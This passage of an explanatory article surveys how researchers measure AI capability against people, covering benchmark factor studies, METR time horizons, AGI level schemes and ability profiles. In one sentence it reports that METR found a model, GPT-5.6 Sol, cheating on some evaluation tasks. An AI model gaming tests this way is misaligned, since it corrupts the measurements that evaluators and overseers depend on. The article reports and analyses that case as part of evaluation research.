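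Factor studies reach similar conclusions with other data. Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models in 2024 and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than intelligence because the tests mostly seemed to measure acquired knowledge. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a share of 75 percent for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both shares are higher than the 40 to 50 percent typical of people, although the studies' methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

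A single number leaves a quarter to a half of the variation in benchmark scores unexplained, and some of that variation has a pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the combinations of benchmarks that best summarized the data behind the index. The first combination captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Models scored high on the second if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. This second pattern was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched what Anthropic was known to be working on.

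Other researchers have found clearer divisions between abilities. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 language models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors explained the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling (the ability to predict text). *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 entries on a public ranking of downloadable models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark worked better than a general factor alone. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one it had got wrong, the combined version identified the correctly answered one about 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the general factor alone. However, many of the entries were modified copies of a few original models, so they provide much less independent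 evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the factor explained 92 percent of the variation on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 percent among those released in the following six months. Among models released after that, the share fell to 64 percent on a set of four benchmarks. Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies at first followed the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialize.

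The samples are too small to establish this. The 92 and 77 percent figures come from seven models each, and the 64 percent figure from four. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the second group of seven, one shuffle in twenty still produced a main factor that explained more than 58 percent. No second factor passed this kind of test in any of the samples large enough for it. Benchmarks near their ceiling may also have contributed to the decline, because the small remaining differences between models are largely noise.

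### Why people do not fit on the same scale

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate because the models in a typical study span several years of rapid progress. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies for a similar reason, since both increase with age, and among adults that correlation mostly disappears. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data for one benchmark runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the later model is better at nearly everything.

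Removing the effect of time weakens the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. Krakauer subtracted the average trend over time from each benchmark, so that each model's score was relative to what was normal for its release date. The general factor then explained 77 percent of the variation among all 19 models with complete scores, down from 90 percent. Much of what remains may reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the number of adjustable values in a model, which has no equivalent in people.

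Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the correlations between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on each of them separately because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. Models trained mainly to write code are weak at mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialized training data is somewhat stronger evidence. If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor partly reflects how companies spend their money.

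The index's difficulty values measure how hard benchmarks are for AI models, not for people. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3, and a person scores 27 percent on the one that models find easier and 88 percent on the one they find harder. The first score implies a capability, C, of −1 and the second implies 5. No single value of C fits both scores, and the midpoint, 2, predicts 88 and 27 percent, the reverse of the person's actual scores.

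People and AI models can lose points on the same test for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 11 people and ten AI models a test in which they had to find hidden tokens by opening boxes without repeating useless searches. People lost points mainly because they forgot where they had looked, and they scored 98 percent when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. Adding a text description with no new information raised GPT-5's score from 63 to 99 percent in one condition.

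The study also included pattern-completion puzzles. People found these harder as text than as pictures, while models tended to do worse on the pictures. Across all the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with the same versions as people did. For the other eight models, difficulty for people was only weakly related to difficulty for the model, or even inversely related. The human sample was tiny, but if all ten models had failed in the same way as people, the pattern would have been easy to notice.

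A scale that includes people needs human scores and probably more than one dimension. Epoch AI publishes separate ratings for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they cover only AI models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model can work or how long it takes to complete a task.

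*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's method. The version METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from looking up a fact to training a program to classify data. About four software engineers usually tried each task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had too few usable attempts and relied on an expert's estimate of the time needed. Each AI model then tried each task several times, and a program scored the results.

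METR's original method fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if t is in minutes, α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Setting p to 0.8 gives the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, which is about nine minutes, a seventh as long. Someone who needs reliable results should therefore use a much shorter horizon than the 50 percent one reported in headlines.

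GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, in early 2026. METR at first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an update from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

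Later figures are much less certain, partly because METR had few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

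*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, examined abilities useful for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update also included work that requires judgment, which a program cannot easily score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence about how well a model does tasks such as choosing a direction for research.

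The horizon also depends on the reference human. METR found that its own engineers did some jobs on its own code about ten times as fast as the outside engineers it had hired. If METR's engineers had been the reference humans, a ten-hour task of this kind would have counted as a one-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest engineers, which the available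 data could not rule out.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

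### The objection to the vertical axis

Graphs of the index show AI improving along a fairly straight line, while graphs of time horizons in hours curve steeply upward. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that both show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

The table shows how this can happen with four imaginary models. It uses two approximate relationships. According to Lewis, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to solving another 6 percent of METR's tasks. According to Epoch AI, a doubling corresponded to about 5 points on the index when it was launched.

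| Model | Tasks solved | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 50% | 145 | 1 hour |
| Second | 56% | 150 | 2 hours |
| Third | 62% | 155 | 4 hours |
| Fourth | 68% | 160 | 8 hours |

The same model is best in all three columns. Each model improves on the previous one by the same amount in tasks solved and on the index, but progress speeds up when measured by the time horizon, where the final step is four times as large as the first.

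To settle the question, capability would have to be measured on an *interval scale*, where one more unit always means the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. Exam scores don't measure ability this way. A student who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not necessarily 50 percent better.

The size of the gaps in the index comes from the S-shaped curve. Going from 27 to 50 percent counts as 1 unit, and going from 50 to 88 percent counts as 2. With a straight line, the second gap would be only 1.65 times the first. Epoch AI's researchers tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fit the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

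Lewis considers the choice of benchmarks a more serious problem than the choice of curve. Researchers write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change along with the models. Progress on the index appears to speed up in 2024, around the time companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But from that year onward researchers also released many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests, so the index may have started to put more weight on what the new models did best. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration could have produced the same data.

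Time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, but Lewis suggests that they share the flaw and so may not confirm the result. About a quarter of METR's tasks were single actions that take people very little time, and most of the rest were longer projects. A longer project requires many correct actions in a row, so a small improvement at each action greatly raises the chance of finishing. Models improving at a steady rate would therefore seem to accelerate when they moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The mixture can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed reduces its horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

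Treating hours as units of capability also leads to strange conclusions. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. By this measure, one product update was a larger advance than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. Lewis offers another reading, in which the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so exponential growth in horizons may amount to steady growth in ability. Lewis calls the choice between the two readings a matter of taste.

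### What defenders of the scales can say

Epoch AI maintains that its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Nobody has measured impressiveness separately, which weakens the claim of linearity. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had been more impressed by the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The index's developers suggested that sparse data on old models might explain the mismatch, or that several releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later gap feel smaller.

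Some defenders accept the point about capability but say it doesn't matter much. One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another compared capability to temperature, which also required a choice between scales, and recommended judging a measure by whether it predicts practical results. The index is useful by that standard, since it roughly predicts a model's score on a benchmark the model has not been tested on.

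METR's measure is easier to defend, because an hour of human work is a real unit whether or not it measures capability. Someone with a ten-hour programming task has good reason to care whether a model's horizon is one hour or twelve. Nguyen and Fithian criticize how METR estimates horizons, but they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis's objection does not apply to the factual claim that the software tasks AI can finish are doubling in length every few months, only to shortening that claim to "AI is improving exponentially".

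Horizons are also only loosely related to economic value. Lewis notes that while horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies found that AI's effect on software developers' speed ranged from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain. Lewis therefore considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI's progress, though they are no safer to extrapolate than horizons. For example, a commenter calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

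Sudden changes in the pace of progress can be measured more reliably than the shape of a long trend. Switching to another smooth scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot create or remove a sharp bend. A bend must come from the models or from a change in the test, and researchers can check whether the test changed by following a fixed set of benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that in simulations its method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. However, simulated benchmarks are more regular than real ones, whose slopes and subjects change from year to year.

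This matters for the claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites progress on the index as part of the evidence. If the benchmarks did not change much over that period, a sharp upward bend in the index is good evidence that something sped up. The factor of two is less certain, because it assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024.

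## Measured profiles of AI against people, 2023 to 2026

A profile can compare people with AI without putting both on a single scale, but researchers still have to decide which abilities to list, which people to compare the AI with, and whether to add up the results.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rated AI systems separately on depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system does a task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks it does that well. The table shows the paper's six levels with some of its 2023 examples.

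| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks online |
| 1. Emerging | An unskilled person, or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
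| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From Level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most mental tasks. ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple programs, but it was rated Emerging overall because it was weaker in mathematics and factual accuracy.

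The scheme helps explain some disagreements about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2023 two researchers argued that language models were already AGI, while OpenAI's charter defined it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place the first definition at Level 1 and the second at Level 4, so the two sides could have agreed about what ChatGPT could do while disagreeing about whether it was AGI.

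The ratings were rough estimates. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 an Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but by their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw. They also left open which tasks count and how many a system has to pass, so two careful readers can give the same system different levels. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100 percent, since people are inconsistent too.

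### The jagged frontier

Another idea from 2023 came from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe the limit of what AI can do as a jagged line. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it, so AI improves work on one and harms work on the other.

The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7 percent of the firm's individual consultants. About half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The others worked on a business case in which they had to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4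 and short training in how to write instructions for it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the writing, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

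On the shoe project, GPT-4 raised quality by 32 percent on average, and the consultants who had done worse in the first exercise gained the most. (Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, had earlier reported 40 percent in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.) On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the correct answer depended on details in a set of interview notes, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given all the material. Training seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups could be chance.

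Graders who did not know the right answer preferred the recommendations written with AI, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager reading them would therefore have had trouble spotting the wrong ones.

The brand case does not show how common such failures are, because it was a single task that the researchers designed to be hard for GPT-4 without a good deal of human guidance. A later model might well solve it. The experiment also measured people working with AI, not AI alone, so part of the loss came from consultants who trusted GPT-4 too much. Although they were working in their own field, they often failed to notice when to distrust it, unlike the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament.

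### Ten abilities with equal weights

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They measure this using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy and grew out of a century of factor studies like Spearman's. Each ability counts for 10 points, so a score of 100 percent means AGI.

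| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into parts that are scored separately. Retrieving memories, for example, is worth 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and 4 for not inventing facts. Both models earned 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts. Neither earned any points for storing memories, which covers requests such as summarizing the end of a draft that the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues supply sample tasks instead of a fixed test, and anyone can judge by hand whether a system can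 do them. This makes the definition harder to game than a public benchmark, but the scores depend more on who is judging.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability in this profile and higher on some, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. But how far it falls short of 100 percent depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 66 percent if knowledge, language and mathematics counted double, and 50 percent if they counted half. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is reasonable, but no experiment shows that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning.

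The scoring also caps each ability at the level of a well-educated adult, so the profile cannot show where AI is ahead of people. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that went on from calculus to original research would score no higher.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with no long-term memory, he argues, is not general, however good its mathematics. He replaces the average with a family of averages:

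average = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, and p sets how far strength in one can offset weakness in another. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. When p is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root, like the cube root in the earlier example with three abilities. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

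| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 is thus either more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, on almost identical scores. (Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the current version of the definition.)

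His alternative is also partly arbitrary. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With a floor of 1 percent instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 percent, not 16. Fourati supports his measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the grid puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24 than to 58. But this is weak support, because the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles.

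His criticism does show that memory storage would matter most under a stricter rule, such as the geometric mean. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 percent would add only three points to the ordinary average, but would lift the geometric mean from 16 percent to roughly 55.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent score belongs to GPT-5, a model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

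### A human sample for each ability

A score of 100 percent represents a well-educated adult, but the sample questions include calculus and the powers of Iran's Guardian Council, on which many well-educated adults would lose points. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, would test people and machines on the same tasks.

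It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text, movement and operating a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a tenth of their score. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately for every faculty.

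The first stage is to give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and include some that people find easy and machines find hard. They should be kept private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent organization should check both the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The sample should match the demographics of the adult population, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school or the equivalent.

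The third stage turns the scores into a profile by calculating the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. Percentiles put very different tasks on a common scale, but they are a poor measure of how far the system is ahead or behind. A system that outperforms everyone in the sample gets the same percentile whether its lead is small or enormous.

Few people are below average at everything, so a system above the median on all ten faculties could match fewer than half the sample on all ten at once. Burnell and colleagues' statement that such a system would match at least half the sample is true of each faculty taken separately. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one adult in eleven would be below the median on all ten, and the other ten would each outscore a system exactly at the median on at least one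 faculty.

Burnell and colleagues published the framework without results, and its three example profiles describe imaginary systems. They thought existing benchmarks were not good enough to profile real systems, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They were working with academic researchers on new benchmarks.

They would test each system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. But it at least measures the product that customers use.

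### A number for jaggedness

If profiles are uneven, how uneven are they? Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to calculate it. They first express each result relative to people:

z = (AI score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. A z of 1 means the system is one standard deviation above the average person, ahead of about 84 percent of people if scores follow a bell curve. To limit the effect of any one extreme result, z values above 3 count as 3, and those below −3 count as −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values across all the tasks. It is zero if the system is ahead of or behind people by the same amount on every task.

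Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Google models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and the first version of the ARC grid puzzles.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, puzzles | Average z | Jaggedness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model does better on both tests, and it is less jagged because it improved more on its weaker one. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues use them only to show the method.

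The example also mixes two reference humans. The human mathematics scores come from students good enough to enter the competition, while the human puzzle scores come from the online workers whom LeGris and colleagues tested. Most adults would get few or none of the competition questions right, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if they were compared with most adults. Gemini 3 Pro's jaggedness would then be about 1.3 instead of 0.9.

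The limit of 3 on z-scores also makes the index harder to interpret as AI improves. A system with a z of 4 on one task and 40 on another would score 3 on both, and so would count as perfectly smooth. A falling index can therefore mean that a model's weaknesses are disappearing, or only that its strengths have passed the limit.

### Uneven progress across model generations

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test that already has extensive human data. They gave these parts to six models, most of them from 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers.

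The models' scores differed greatly between abilities. All six scored above the 99th percentile of people in working memory, and five scored at or above it in verbal comprehension. In perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and noticing what is missing from a picture, five scored below the 1st percentile and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th.

The working-memory result seems to conflict with the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 10 for the same ability. But the tasks differ. The Wechsler tasks involve repeating and rearranging numbers and letters, which language models do well. Hendrycks and colleagues allotted only 2 of the 10 points to text and the other 8 to sounds, images, video and combinations of these. Profiles can therefore use the same name for an ability while measuring different things, so comparing their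 scores requires checking the tasks.

Because the models scored at the top or bottom of so many Wechsler scales, the researchers wrote harder tests of the same kinds. The new tests use sequences of up to 1,600 numbers, compared with a maximum of eight or nine in the Wechsler test. The researchers gave the new tests to six versions of Gemini, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of them.

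| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Reversing number sequences | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The algebra puzzles are useful for comparing how models handle words and pictures, because both versions use the same kind of equations. In each, several balanced scales show how much different shapes weigh, and the model has to balance another scale. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasize that models learned to do this much sooner in words than in pictures, and suggest that the models' design favors language.

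The paper's figures fit a delay better than a lasting barrier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points lower with pictures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of 39 puzzles in both forms. The paper also describes progress on visual organization as largely stagnant, although the score for finding missing parts rose 16 points over the last two models. That test has only 49 pictures, so the newest model's true score could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent.

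These later results compare models only with one another, so they cannot show whether Gemini has passed the average adult at completing patterns. The researchers had also chosen rarer words to make the vocabulary test harder, but the models did about as well on these as on the common ones.

### Four axes and nine groups of people

The profiles so far start with a list of abilities that researchers chose, but a list can also be derived from the test scores. In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the Epoch Capabilities Index to give each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. They also added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

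Their model predicts a score on each benchmark with an S-shaped curve, as the original index does:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

C₁ to C₄ are the test-taker's four abilities. The loadings, a₁ to a₄, set how much the benchmark depends on each ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The guessing floor, g, is the score someone would get by chance, such as 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. If the weighted abilities add up to the difficulty, σ is one half, and the predicted score on that exam is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63 percent.

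Adding the abilities together lets strength in one make up for weakness in another, which Fourati objected to. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The main difficulty was a shortage of data. In a table with a row for every test-taker and a column for every benchmark, only 6 percent of the cells had scores, about six per row. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes.

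Two assumptions made the runs agree on the axes. The strict one is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The weaker one is that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the one before, unless the scores suggest otherwise. With both assumptions, four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one axis did.

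The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The last column of the table gives their projections, which assume that the best models keep improving at their recent rate.

| Axis | Best AI models in August 2026 | Projected crossing dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine human groups | Already passed |
| Long tasks ("agentic capabilities") | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts, mid-2027 |
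| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Above average people, below experts | Domain expert, spring 2027; top performer, mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | Apparently below people | None |

AI's lead in scientific knowledge has the best support. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94.6 percent and people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 81.2 percent. On a test of chemistry relevant to weapons, the figures were 80.9 and 43.3 percent. The experts probably scored below half because the test covers more chemistry than any one chemist remembers. The researchers say the scientific knowledge axis reflects wide recall more than the ability to do science.

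People's apparent lead on the older tests means very little. Nobody had run the benchmarks that best define that axis on a model newer than mid-2024, and many of the models tested already scored around 90 percent.

The other two comparisons depend heavily on the assumptions. The abstract-puzzle axis gets its name from three benchmarks that have human scores from average people, skilled generalists and a panel, but none from domain experts. Experts rank above generalists on this axis largely because of the rule that experts are never worse than generalists. For long tasks, the list of human scores includes none for the three benchmarks that best define the axis.

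Many of the available human scores come from very few people. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the 40 percent score for skilled generalists comes from one doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics. The 90 percent score for experts comes from one student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Whether AI is ahead of people can depend on which human score is used. For the first version of the ARC puzzles, the four-axis study gives the average person's score as 77 percent, while Morris and colleagues used 64.2 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent, which is above the second figure but below the first.

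The ten final runs produced the same axes, but even with both assumptions they differed in where they placed the human groups. Four runs placed them much lower on long tasks and somewhat higher on abstract puzzles than the other six did, and fit the scores just as well. In those four, AI is about to pass every human group on long tasks but has not yet reached the average person on puzzles. The dates in the table come from the other six runs, and dates from the four differ from them by a few months to several years.

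The 95 percent ranges within the majority runs also extend years past the central dates, in some cases to 2035. A forecast of "spring 2027" for AI to pass domain experts at abstract puzzles is therefore the middle of a wide range, and the experts in that comparison never took the main tests.

### Rating the demands of each task

An axis derived from scores can also shift when the test-takers change. If every model in a study can do something, or none can, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis doesn't detect it. The ADeLe Team makes this argument against both the factor studies and the Epoch index. The team thinks the changing mix of models and a narrow choice of tests explain why some researchers found one factor among language models and others found three.

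ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) starts from the questions instead. It has 18 scales, including attention, reasoning, metacognition and knowledge of various sciences, and each scale has written rules for judging how much of the ability a question demands. The volume scale rates how long a task would take a person, which is close to METR's measure.

Researchers can use the ratings to see where a model begins to fail. Suppose a chemistry question demands level 4 knowledge of chemistry but only level 2 reasoning. A model that usually succeeds up to level 3 in chemistry will probably get it wrong, however well it reasons. On this view, AI's ability to reason is a matter of degree, and researchers can find the level at which each model's reasoning begins to fail.

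The team, which published the method in Nature in 2026, tested it by predicting which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. On new kinds of task, the predictions distinguished a correctly answered question from a wrongly answered one between 73 and 85 percent of the time. The predictions were most accurate for GPT-4o.

Rating the questions also reveals badly labeled tests. The team examined 14 benchmarks and found that nine, including one called "Reasoning", measured none of the abilities they were supposed to measure. A profile that relies on benchmarks' names may therefore misstate which abilities were tested.

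The team argues that the frameworks of Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues cannot predict results well because they lack general scales of this kind. But the team wants others to adopt ADeLe, so it has an interest in the comparison, and DeepMind's framework had no results to compare with. The team also concedes that the initial list of abilities matters less than whether it predicts anything, which is a fair standard for all these profiles.

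ADeLe's published profiles are already out of date, because the most advanced of the 15 language models they cover is OpenAI's o1. To place people on the same scales, researchers would need to have them answer the same rated questions, under conditions specified as carefully as those in DeepMind's plan.

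## People and AI compared on eight dimensions at the end of 2026

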